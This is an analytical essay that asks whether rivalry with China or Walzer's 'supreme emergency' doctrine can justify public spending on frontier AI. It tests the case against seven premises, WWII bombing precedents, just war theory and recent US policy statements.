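# National-security necessity and supreme emergency as justifications for state spending on frontier AI

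## The argument that rivalry with China requires public money for frontier AI

The rivalry argument is that competition with China makes it necessary for a state to fund frontier AI despite the risks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Part of what governments spend on AI research, military software, computing centres and testing commercial products ends up supporting these systems. It is odd for a state to pay for them, because the heads of several companies that build them also warn that they could do enormous harm. Officials who favour paying anyway usually answer that China is building them too, and that a world in which China gets ahead would be worse.

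The argument came up publicly in September 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. A day later, reporters asked President Donald Trump about the idea. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

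Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the best humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A race is AI development in which the main motive is to develop advanced AI before a rival does. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills many millions of people or does comparable lasting harm, including human extinction. One route to catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and can no longer correct. Alignment is the work of preventing AI systems from having such unintended goals.

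American officials now use "superintelligence" more broadly. Trump told the United Nations that US documents would call all AI "super intelligence" (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*), and the website that carries the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's priorities. A federal programme with superintelligence in its name may therefore not involve systems that outthink people.

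### Why the spending needs a defence

Most public spending needs no special justification. A legislature that buys a bridge should get good value and obey the law, and voters who dislike the bridge can say so at the next election. Frontier AI is different because the technology itself may be dangerous, and most of the people it would harm never agreed to the risk. American taxpayers can at least vote, but a farmer in Kenya has no vote in Washington or Beijing and would die in the same catastrophe. People and states that bear the risks of the rivalry without being party to it are bystanders.

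Governments routinely impose risks without asking each citizen, as when they license cars and nuclear reactors, so lack of consent alone does not make it wrong to impose a risk. But the risk from a reactor is small and local, the people near it share in the electricity, and they can vote out the government that approved it. The state needs a much stronger reason to impose a risk that could kill everyone when many of those at risk have no say.

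One can also avoid the problem by denying the hazard, as Trump partly did in Ireland. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot". His critics and supporters both tend to hear him as downplaying the danger. *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears* (Feng and Martínez, 2026) contrasts his talk of a race with China with the industry's fear that the technology could destroy humanity. If Trump is right, the rivalry argument is almost redundant, because a safe and enormously useful technology deserves support whatever China does. The argument matters to someone who grants the danger and wants to spend the money regardless. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, grants more of the danger than Trump does. He told reporters that AI needs safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", and that losing the edge to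 China "would be a national security threat".

### Terms from the ethics of war

Just war theory is the branch of ethics concerned with when a state may fight and what it may do while fighting. For centuries, just war theorists have studied the closely related question of when a government may knowingly endanger the lives of people who have done nothing to forfeit their safety.

In the just war tradition, the rules about going to war (*jus ad bellum*) include a just cause, a reasonable prospect of success and last resort. The rules about conduct in war (*jus in bello*) include noncombatant immunity, which forbids deliberate attacks on people who take no part in the fighting. Both sets include necessity and proportionality. Necessity requires that no less harmful option would avert the danger well enough. Proportionality requires that the harm averted is great enough to justify the harm or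 risk imposed. A policy can meet either condition and fail the other. For example, burning down a house to stop a plague might be proportionate but unnecessary if soap would also stop it.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer added the idea of a supreme emergency, an imminent danger to a community's survival and deepest values, so grave that its leaders may override a moral rule that normally binds them. Philosophers also distinguish a justified act, which was permissible, from an excused act, which was wrong but for which the agent is not fully to blame, as when someone acts under duress. Defenders of AI spending seldom say whether they are claiming a justification or an excuse. This matters because other states may fairly resist a wrong even if they are willing to forgive it.

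The comparison with AI is imperfect. Funding a data centre is not an act of war, and those who vote for it do not intend to kill anyone, so noncombatant immunity does not apply directly. The closer parallel is harm that a commander foresees but does not intend, which must be necessary and proportionate. The comparison is still fair because officials have asked for wartime latitude, as the Pentagon's strategy shows.

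### The seven premises

Spelled out, the rivalry argument needs seven claims. Few of its proponents state them all.

1. A rival's lead would be disastrous. A defender must show that a Chinese lead would threaten the survival or basic liberties of other countries; lost market share is not enough.
2. The danger is near. A defender must show that the lead could open up soon enough that waiting for better evidence would forfeit the chance to prevent it.
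3. Public funding averts the danger. A defender must show that the state's money changes the outcome, given everything private investors are already spending.
4. Nothing less dangerous would avert it. A defender must compare funding with the alternatives, such as chip export controls or an agreement with Beijing, and show that each falls too far short.
5. The cost is proportionate. A defender must show that the harm averted, weighted by its likelihood, outweighs the harm and risk that the funding creates, including the risk to bystanders.
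6. The state did not make the emergency. A defender must show that the danger does not come in large part from the state's own racing.
7. The exception will end. A defender must name the event or date after which the usual limits on imposing such risks return.

The argument needs all of its claims to be true. Someone who was 90 percent sure of each of seven independent claims should be only about 48 percent sure of the whole set. These claims are not independent (a technology that makes a lead permanent would probably also make the danger sudden), so the figure only illustrates how doubts can add up. The consequences also depend on which claim is false. If export controls would do the job, the state should spend its effort there. If no end date exists, the danger may still be real, but the state is asking for a standing permission.

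Public money that speeds up one side may also increase the danger by pushing the other to neglect safety. A public programme large enough to decide the outcome of the rivalry could therefore be harder to defend as proportionate.

### Who makes the argument, and in what words

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI plausible by 2027. He argued that automated researchers would then make years of progress in a much shorter time and produce superintelligence, which would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage. He thought private companies could neither keep the secrets from Chinese spies nor manage superintelligence, so he expected the US government to end up running the project. He also made the argument's best point about safety, which is that only a country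 with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to take precautions.

Five months later the idea reached Congress in an official document, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating" for the AI supply chain, the top grade in a defence system that makes suppliers fill the most urgent orders first. All 12 members voted for the report as a whole. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every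 task, which is closer to superintelligence. The recommendation includes no cost estimate, no safety condition and no end point other than acquiring AGI. The next year's report gave AI less prominence. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that it called for a national push on quantum technology, with AI mentioned in brackets.

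The Trump administration embraced the idea of an AI race but left most of the building to companies. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance", which it likens to the space race. In the epigraph, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Much of the rest concerns prosperity, including new drugs, new materials and construction jobs. The plan calls for government to clear the way for "private-sector-led innovation", and justifies this about as much by economic growth as by danger. Achieving dominance is also a much larger aim than preventing a rival's dominance, and only the latter could count as self-defence.

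The bluntest official statement came from the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In a six-page strategy dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and told staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". The memo contains no estimate of either risk and no example of what imperfect alignment might cause. It is about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, so Hegseth was not directly weighing the danger of training a more powerful model. But he listed testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The trade press noticed the tone at once, as in Defense One's *Grok is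 in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and the Navy has since copied the trade-off into its own strategy, according to The Decoder.

By the summer of 2026 the argument was common in Congress. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), Representative Brian Babin of Texas took up Trump's phrase "whatever it takes" and hoped the country would stay in front "for generations to come". Senator Jim Banks's office's *JUST IN* (2026) reports that two members of Congress described the contest as an "indefinite race". *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), also from Banks's office, reports that one of them, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said two days earlier that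 the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Mast's remedy, though, was to keep American chips out of Chinese hands, which is an alternative to funding a race and so bears on whether the funding is necessary.

Most of these speakers only assert that losing would be disastrous, but Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, gave a reason, which Marc Thiessen (2026) quoted in his *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more missiles. AI helps to build better AI, so the leader's systems improve faster than the follower's, and a lead once lost may be "never recoverable". If this is right, it supports the claims that the danger is grave and that it is near. It would also give Beijing the same reason to hurry.

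None of these statements specifies when the exception would end. Babin's "generations" and the congressmen's "indefinite" suggest a long or open-ended one, and Hegseth's foreseeable future has no clear limit. The statements also do not address whether Washington helped create the emergency.

Chinese officials make a similar case. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials in both countries now argue that leadership in AI is critical to growth, military power and national security, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. But at the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said the two largest powers had a responsibility to keep AI under human control,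 according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read American policy since January 2025 as a deliberate sequence in which the state loosens regulation and then steers industry's resources.

### What states buy

Spending speeds up frontier AI if next year's best model would be weaker, or arrive later, without it. The rivalry argument has to justify this kind of spending, but a surprising amount fails the test.

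The Genesis Mission is the clearest case. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to bring the government's scientific data onto one platform and speed up research with AI. The order called it a "historic national effort" (quoted by TRT World), and it was compared at the time to the Manhattan Project, as in AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025). The mission had no defined budget at launch. In July 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put its funding at $5 billion, drawn from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, in a year when he expected total federal research funding to fall. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) lists research awards, datasets and facilities among the uses of the money. The mission mostly funds AI for physics and biology, and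 little of the money would train a frontier model.

The same week, the White House proposed to shift a much larger budget, the roughly $200 billion a year in federal research funding, from universities towards individual scientists and AI projects. It argued that China had reached parity in research spending, "a situation America did not face even during the Cold War" (Chow, 2026, *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*). Only part of the budget would go to AI, and the plan reallocates existing money, so it looks more like a change in priorities than a response to an emergency.

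Private investment in AI far exceeds the public sums. Babin put venture investment in American AI companies in 2025 at about $194 billion, so the entire $5 billion for Genesis is less than 3 percent of one year's venture investment. Anyone who claims that public funding prevents a Chinese lead has to explain what it adds to private investment.

| What the state buys | Terms | Does it speed up the frontier? |
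|---|---|---|
| AGI programme on the Manhattan Project model (a 2024 proposal) | Multiyear contracts and top supply priority; no sum named (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission) | Yes, by design |
| Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each, announced in 2025 | Partly: the department buys existing models, but its demand rewards newer ones |
| Military computing | "Substantial resources"; no sum named (Department of War) | Partly, if companies train on it or count on its business |
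| Genesis Mission | $5 billion (Kovac) | Little |
| Federal computing and purchases for makers of American open-weight models, which anyone can download (a November 2026 request from two House chairmen) | No sum named (The Jerusalem Post) | Partly: it strengthens developers just behind the leaders |
| Testing, interpretability and biosecurity | Listed in the Action Plan (White House) | No; some of it lowers the risk |
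| Chinese state funds | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for AI, set up in 2025; 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for chips, set up in 2024 | Partly, chiefly by easing the shortage of chips |

Safety work is partly a way to compete, because a more reliable model is also more useful. Some of the strongest government help involves little money, such as a DX rating, which would move AI companies to the front of the queue for parts. The Action Plan directs agencies with discretionary AI funds to consider a state's regulatory climate and to limit awards where its rules may make the funding less effective, which puts pressure on states to avoid safeguards. Trump is also launching an initiative whose stated aim is dominance, according to Fox News' *Trump launching 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure American dominance*.

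### The ordinary case and the emergency case

People make two different arguments in the name of national security. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, separated them when he told a House committee that the United States is in two races with China (Beall, 2025). One is the familiar great-power contest for an economic and military edge. The other is a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation".

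The ordinary security case belongs to the first of Beall's races. On this view, a prudent government keeps up with a rival in AI, as it would in ships or satellites, because the technology matters in war. This case needs only modest proof because the usual moral limits still apply, and a programme that endangered the public would have to stop or change. The emergency case is that the danger from a rival is so great that the state may go ahead even though the technology might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Only the emergency case needs all seven premises.

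Proponents switch between describing a familiar contest with China and describing a threat to national survival that allows no delay. *'Let's race, not wrestle'* (2026) recounts that Trump presented AI as a contest that settles everything, then eleven days later hosted Xi at the White House and called their relationship a "truly great friendship". The two governments extended their trade truce by two months and went on disagreeing about AI. Friendly summits prove little either way, since American and Soviet leaders also met cordially while their countries had thousands of warheads pointed at each other. But they fit a familiar contest better than an urgent threat to national survival.

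The dispute narrows when spending is sorted by the case it needs. Testing laboratories, cleaner federal datasets and AI for materials science need only the ordinary case, and many people who fear superintelligence would gladly fund them. A crash programme to reach AGI first needs the full emergency case. Military purchasing falls in between. A soldier who uses an existing model to summarise reports adds little to the danger, and by June 2026 the Pentagon's in-house AI platform had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch the previous December. But Hegseth also made delivering the newest models to troops within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying them, which rewards vendors for speed. He defended that speed by asking his staff to tolerate imperfect alignment and to judge risk as though at war. Because that argument relies on the emergency case, the department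 owes the public the rest of that case, including the date on which the emergency ends.

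## Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency

Hegseth told his staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", but governments at war still have to obey moral rules. The best-known account of when they may break one is Walzer's, which concerns the rule of noncombatant immunity. He set out the account in chapters 14 and 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and added to it in a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", collected in *Arguing About War* (2004).

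### Four ways to treat the rules

The rules of conduct bind both sides in a war equally, so a country resisting an aggressor may lose because it obeys them. Walzer lists four responses. Leaders can ignore the rules whenever that would help them win, loosen them in proportion to the justice of their cause, or obey them whatever happens. The fourth response, which he defends, is to obey the rules until a catastrophe is imminent and then break them.

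Walzer uses the term "sliding scale" for the idea that the rules of war loosen gradually as a side's cause becomes more just, and sums it up as "the more justice, the more right". The idea has some appeal because most people feel that the victim of an invasion deserves more latitude than the invader, but nearly every army believes in its own cause and would claim that latitude. The rules would gradually weaken, and soldiers could do terrible things with a clear conscience because they would think their victims had fewer rights than other people.

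Walzer doubts that many people could accept the absolute view, "do justice even if the heavens fall", if it meant losing their whole political community. His own maxim is "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". The rule holds in full until that point, however good the cause, and after it an act need only be useful and proportionate.

When Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", he was claiming that America had the better cause. On the sliding scale, such a claim would justify some latitude, but on Walzer's view it justifies none until disaster is close.

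### Churchill's phrase

Winston Churchill called Britain's position a "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he was the minister in charge of the Royal Navy. He wanted to mine neutral Norway's coastal waters to stop ships from carrying Swedish iron ore to Germany. He argued that Britain was fighting on behalf of small nations, so it could set aside their neutral rights for a time.

Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the cabinet was hoping for a quick victory when it approved the plan. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which knew Britain had been planning for months, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war. Walzer calls the British move "a piece of expediency".

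Philosophers usually discuss the doctrine through the later bombing of Germany, but the Norwegian case is closer to the rivalry argument. Norway was neutral, and Britain put Norwegians at risk to gain an advantage over Germany. Walzer concedes that a neutral government may be blind or selfish when it fails to see that it could be the next victim, but he denies that another country may decide to risk the lives of the neutral country's people unless the emergency is real. Someone who defends American AI spending because an American lead would also protect Kenya is making Churchill's argument about Norway, so that defense also requires a real emergency.

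### The conditions

For Walzer, an emergency is supreme only if the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He adds that leaders must have no other way of fighting and winning.

Walzer insists on the nature of the danger because leaders tend to rely only on how near it is. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that any country with its back to the wall would bomb cities, whatever treaties it had signed. Walzer replies that leaders say their backs are to the wall whenever they are about to lose, and that losing can mean anything from a minor loss of territory to the murder of millions. He therefore judges the danger by what would happen to people after the defeat.

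Walzer's test case is Nazism. He assumes, without arguing the point at length, that the consequences of a Nazi victory would have been "immeasurably awful", while he considers Imperial Japan's expansion more ordinary. He allows that a threat to a single nation could be enough for a supreme emergency if it were of the Nazi kind, though he says so "not without hesitation and worry". He worries because a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save himself, and he cannot fully explain why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself. Counting lives does not explain it, because large nations would then have more rights than small ones.

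In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer describes a supreme emergency as an imminent threat to both a community's "deepest values" and its survival as a group. He sees a community as connecting the dead, the living and the unborn, so destroying it ends a way of life as well as individual lives. He ranks only the destruction of humanity as a greater loss, and therefore forbids any remedy that would bring on a worse disaster, a limit clearly relevant to AI.

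### The bombing of German cities

In June 1940 Royal Air Force crews still had orders to identify and aim at particular targets. After the German raid on Coventry that November, they were ordered to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 they were ordered to aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought that raids on working-class districts could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. Walzer estimates that the campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured 780,000.

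Part of the reason was poor accuracy. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the bombers sent attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it, which is little more than one in five of the planes sent. A commander who aimed at a factory with those odds could hardly claim that the damage to the streets around it was accidental.

Between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942, Germany was winning everywhere and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking it. Walzer asks whether he would have bombed German cities if Germany would probably have won otherwise. Nobody could have known that the bombing would work. Leaders had to wager a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against an evil too large to measure. He thinks they could make that wager if they had studied the case closely, looked for alternatives, and were not acting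 out of hysterical or self-serving fear. He admits that the scenario is partly a "fantasy", since experts disagreed at the time about what else the bombers could do.

The permission to bomb German cities ended in about the summer of 1942. In July, Churchill wrote that the Russian army's successes and America's entry into the war had opened other possibilities. The raids continued and grew, up to the destruction of Dresden in 1945, and most of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. Officials later said that the bombing would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this defence because only the prospect of a disastrous defeat, not a faster victory or one with fewer deaths, can justify breaking the rule against attacking civilians.

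Walzer condemns the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on similar grounds. The vast slaughter that American leaders said the bomb averted was the one their own invasion and firebombing would have caused, and they planned the invasion because they would accept nothing less than unconditional surrender. If the danger is what a state itself will otherwise do, the state can avert it by changing its aims. The rivalry argument's sixth premise, that the state did not make the emergency, rests on the same idea.

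### Why the guilt remains

Walzer thinks the British bombing of German cities wronged the civilians it killed, even in 1940, whereas an ambulance driver who runs a red light with a dying patient wrongs nobody. The civilians had done nothing to lose their rights, and the justice of Britain's cause could not take those rights away. Walzer calls leaders who kill civilians in a supreme emergency "murderers, though in a good cause". In an earlier essay about politicians with "dirty hands", he had argued that leaders sometimes ought to do wrong, and ought to feel guilty afterwards.

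There is a practical reason for this apparent contradiction. A government has little reason to stop at the first opportunity unless its leaders believe they are committing a crime, and Britain did not stop in 1942.

Walzer does not propose trials, and he admits that he does not know exactly how to assign the blame. He discusses Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from 1942. After the war the government denied Harris the peerage that other well-known commanders received, and Westminster Abbey had a plaque for the dead of Fighter Command but none for the bomber crews. Walzer thinks this treatment was cruel, because Harris had done what his government wanted, but better than nothing, because it was an indirect way of admitting the wrong. He thinks it would have been better still if Churchill had told the country plainly about the wrong done for its survival.

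So Walzer thinks the early bombing was justified and the leaders did what they ought to have done, but the victims still have a complaint against them. The philosopher Brian Orend finds this muddled and would call the bombing excused rather than justified. In his view, a country in a supreme emergency faces a moral tragedy in which every option is wrong. He compares such a country to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. We might forgive the man because he acted out of terror, but we would not say he did right.

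Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments do not decide in the way Orend describes. Orend's description might fit a soldier who panics under fire. But Churchill's ministers discussed the bombing in committees, with time to weigh the alternatives, and they would have excluded any colleague overcome by animal terror. I find no good answer to this objection in Orend's account, and it matters for public spending because governments approve spending even more slowly than air raids.

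### Objections to the doctrine

Philosophers call views like Walzer's threshold deontology: a moral rule holds whatever the consequences until they become bad enough. Critics ask why outcomes should count for nothing just below the threshold and for nearly everything just above it. Christopher Toner suggested in 2005 that the threshold is reached when the damage would tend to destroy the institution of morality itself, and thought this was probably what Walzer meant. Primoratz cannot make sense of a threat to morality itself, because even in Nazi and Soviet camps both prisoners and guards went on making moral judgements.

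Stephen Nathanson, another critic, finds two different thresholds in Walzer. The first is a threat to "everything decent in our lives", which is so loose that many Americans would have applied it to the attacks of September 2001, and the attackers' supporters would have applied it to America. The second, the extermination or enslavement of a nation, is clear enough, but Nathanson doubts that Britain faced it in 1940. Vagueness alone does not refute the doctrine, since people can misapply any moral rule and some cases are clear. It is a more serious problem when the government that wants the exemption also decides whether the threat meets the threshold. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the idea might apply neutrally, so that a country's enemies could use it too.

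The philosopher C.A.J. Coady objects that Walzer favours states. In the 1977 book Walzer discussed supreme emergency only as a problem for states, and he elsewhere condemned terrorism by other groups without exception. Coady asks why a stateless people, a huge corporation or a desperate individual should not have the same exemption. If they all have it, the exemption is no longer rare, and Coady concludes that nobody should have it. Walzer later conceded that a group facing genocide might qualify. Primoratz would extend the exemption only to peoples, with or without a state. He argues that a people, unlike a company, provides the whole framework of its members' lives.

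Daniel Statman pointed out in 2006 that discussions of supreme emergency usually assume that the victims of the forbidden act belong to the group that poses the threat. Walzer's defence of bombing does not depend on German civilians being guilty, but the assumption makes the bombing easier to accept. Walzer himself says that deliberately killing French civilians would have been harder to defend. AI spending puts the whole world at risk, so the assumption cannot make it easier to accept.

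Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues for keeping the rule against attacking civilians without exceptions. He thinks the supreme emergency exemption contradicts Walzer's own theory of rights, weakens the most important protection civilians have, and rests on bad history and bad strategy. Britain's choice in 1940 looked like one between bombing cities and doing nothing because the air force had spent two decades preparing to bomb cities. Hugh Trenchard, its first head, wanted to defeat the enemy nation and leave the enemy army to the soldiers. The officer John Slessor had proposed in the early 1930s that bombers attack supply lines and headquarters instead, as American bombers later did before the Normandy landings. The city raids also failed to cripple Germany, which produced more than three times as much in July 1944 as in February 1942.

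Bellamy's historical argument weakens the doctrine less than he thinks. Walzer already requires that leaders have no alternative, so if Slessor's plan would have worked, the doctrine did not apply in 1940. To refute it, Bellamy must show that leaders always have an alternative, and one air campaign is not enough evidence for that. His point about how governments come to lack alternatives is more useful. A government that spends ten years paying for faster AI and nothing on ways to verify a treaty may reach a crisis with speed as its only option, and then justify its choice as necessary.

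*Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer against the charge of inconsistency. Lund finds the doctrine morally troubling but tightly confined, and thinks it fits Walzer's belief in several kinds of moral consideration, the value he places on political community, and his doubts about how much abstract philosophy can settle. This is a fair reply to Bellamy's first complaint, since someone can value both rights and communities and put communities first only in extreme cases. However, leaders may still claim the exemption too often.

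Primoratz tries to reduce that danger by narrowing the exemption. On his "moral disaster" view, leaders may override civilian immunity only to prevent the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. The loss of a state's independence is not enough, and neither is enslavement, partly because enslaved people, unlike the dead, can hope for freedom later. He also rejects Walzer's wager, arguing that even in a desperate situation leaders must hold back unless they have very strong reasons to believe that the killing will work and that nothing else will.

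### Whether the doctrine can cover a budget

Walzer's doctrine concerns the deliberate killing of civilians, whereas a vote for an AI programme is closer to an attack that endangers people nearby without targeting them.

The traditional test for such attacks is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to medieval Catholic thinkers. An act with a foreseen bad effect is permissible if the act itself is legitimate, if its direct effect is acceptable, if the agent intends only the good effect and does not use the bad one as a means, and if the good is great enough to make up for the bad. Walzer thinks this is too permissive, because soldiers can kill a great many people without intending to. He adds that a soldier must try to reduce the foreseeable harm, "accepting costs to himself".

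His example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to clear cellars that might hold German troops. Richards shouted a warning before throwing in his bombs, even though a German inside could then have come out shooting. At one cellar, a young French woman came up the steps just as he was about to pull the pin. Walzer also describes the Allied attacks on the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, which were meant to slow German work on an atomic bomb. The Allies sent commandos because an air raid was more likely to kill civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. After the Germans tightened security, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 civilians. Walzer accepts the bombing because the Allies had first tried the method that was safer for civilians.

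Walzer says civilians deserve "due care", but he does not put a number on it. How much risk a soldier may impose on them depends on the target, the urgency and the available technology. He compares this to a gas company working under a street. The residents have a right to strict safety standards, but the company may relax them if a neighbouring street is about to explode. This is the closest thing in the book to the Pentagon's argument about imperfect alignment. By the same reasoning, a government may relax its safety standards in an emergency, but it has to show that the danger is real and imminent.

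On this view, a state that funds AI needs no special exemption, and the ordinary requirements of necessity, proportionality and due care apply. Bellamy's position leads to the same conclusion, though it is surprisingly permissive. He forbids intentionally killing civilians even in a supreme emergency, but in such an emergency he would allow almost any number of unintended civilian deaths in attacks on important military targets, and would not require soldiers to take extra risks to prevent them.

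The political theorist Michael Neu disagrees with the whole division. He argues that modern war foreseeably kills innocent people, so the moral problem that Walzer reserves for supreme emergencies already arises whenever a state fights. If he is right, the absence of intent does not clear the government that funds a dangerous technology. It has knowingly exposed people who never agreed to the risk. The difference between intending a death and foreseeing it also seems to matter less as the number of possible deaths grows, although it does not vanish, because a government that intends no harm will welcome safeguards and a government that uses harm as a means will not. (Walzer's view of nuclear deterrence, which threatens civilians on purpose, belongs with the second kind.)

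Richards knew that his bomb would kill anyone in the cellar, but nobody knows whether a more powerful AI model will kill anyone. That uncertainty does not by itself justify imposing the risk. In the preface to the 2006 edition, Walzer discussed the case for invading Iraq and argued that leaders may not rely on an optimistic estimate of the harm that other people will suffer. A president who expects AI to be "more good than bad, but by a lot" makes that kind of estimate about people both inside and outside his country.

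### Emergencies without an enemy

Neither of Walzer's two conditions strictly requires an enemy. A pandemic could threaten a community's survival too. Suppose a deadly strain of flu is emerging among poor farming families who know nothing about it, and the only way to stop it is to isolate them by force or make them take drugs that sometimes kill. If a supreme emergency can permit the bombing of German civilians, it is hard to see why it could not permit these measures.

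The same reasoning applies to loss of control over AI. It could threaten every community at once, so a government might invoke supreme emergency to close an AI company or seize its computers as readily as to fund one. Whether the doctrine supports spending or restriction depends on which danger is nearer and worse.

Extended this way, the doctrine would also apparently let a small country save itself by a measure that killed far more people than it had citizens, provided that the deaths were spread thinly and no other community disappeared. This follows from the weight Walzer gives to the survival of a community. Few people would accept that result, so an American plea of emergency over AI cannot rest on America's survival alone if the remedy endangers far more people elsewhere.

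### Rules for preparing for war

Most just war theory starts when a state is deciding whether to fight. A smaller literature on just preparation for war, or *jus ante bellum*, covers what states may do earlier, while building weapons and armies. In 2023, Mitt Regan, a law professor, and Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher, applied it to weapons that use AI. They proposed that a state must test such a weapon rigorously before using it, and review whether it can comply with international law. They also proposed that the state must develop the weapon in ways that make other states less likely to feel threatened and rush out their own without proper testing.

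These two duties are the nearest existing rules for public spending on AI before a war, although a general-purpose model is not a weapon and most of its uses are civilian. They do not forbid the spending, but they make a government responsible for how its programme looks from abroad, which the usual forms of the rivalry argument leave out. The congressional commission's 2024 proposal would do badly on both, since it included no safety condition and made racing its stated aim. Hegseth's board for waiving non-statutory requirements is hard to reconcile with the duty to test. The second duty is weaker if a rival would hurry whatever the state did, and judging that requires evidence about the rival.

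### What the rivalry argument must prove

Orend's version makes the weakest moral claim, since those who invoke it ask only to be forgiven. It also fits AI spending worst, because Congress approves multiyear contracts after months of hearings and drafts, and its members could not plausibly say that terror had overcome their judgement.

On Walzer's terms, defenders of a crash programme must show that a Chinese lead is close, that it would bring something comparable to Nazi rule, and that they have no other way to prevent it. They would not have to prove that the programme would work, because he allows a wager. The programme would have to stop once other ways became available. Walzer's emergency lasted about two years, whereas Babin hoped that America would lead "for generations to come". Defenders would also have to admit the wrong to the people they had put at risk. A government can ordinarily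 do this afterwards and compensate the survivors, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate. The admission would therefore have to come first, as a published estimate of the risk and a plain statement of who bears it.

Primoratz's version is stricter. Defenders would have to show that a Chinese lead threatened the extermination or expulsion of a people, not only its domination, and they would need very strong evidence that the programme would prevent this. Primoratz excludes enslavement because he assumes that an enslaved people may be free again some day, but Brose's claim that a lost lead in AI might never be recoverable implies that its subjection could be permanent. A defender who could prove that a rival's rule would be permanent would have a case for widening Primoratz's list of qualifying threats.

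If deaths from AI count as foreseen but unintended, defenders of the spending need not compare China to Nazi Germany. They must show that no less dangerous policy would be enough, that the danger averted outweighs the risk to everyone exposed, and that the government has made sacrifices to reduce that risk, for instance by delaying a release to finish testing. On Neu's view, they would have to meet these conditions and still concede that they had wronged the people exposed.

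These readings are hard to combine. A government that relies on ordinary necessity and proportionality because it cannot show an emergency has to take ordinary care. It cannot then cite an emergency to justify cutting the tests short, which is roughly what the Pentagon's memo does.

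## Whether a Chinese lead in AI is a grave and imminent danger

The first two premises of the rivalry argument are that a Chinese lead would be disastrous and that it is near. The first rests mostly on arguments about AI systems that nobody has built, while the second can be partly checked against things people can measure now, such as how well Chinese models perform and how many chips their makers can buy.

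### How a lead could become domination

The argument begins with Brose's point that AI helps to build better AI, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they think this loop has arguably begun, because coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

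If ten years of progress fit into one, a country seven months ahead of its rival would have a lead equivalent to almost six years at the earlier pace.

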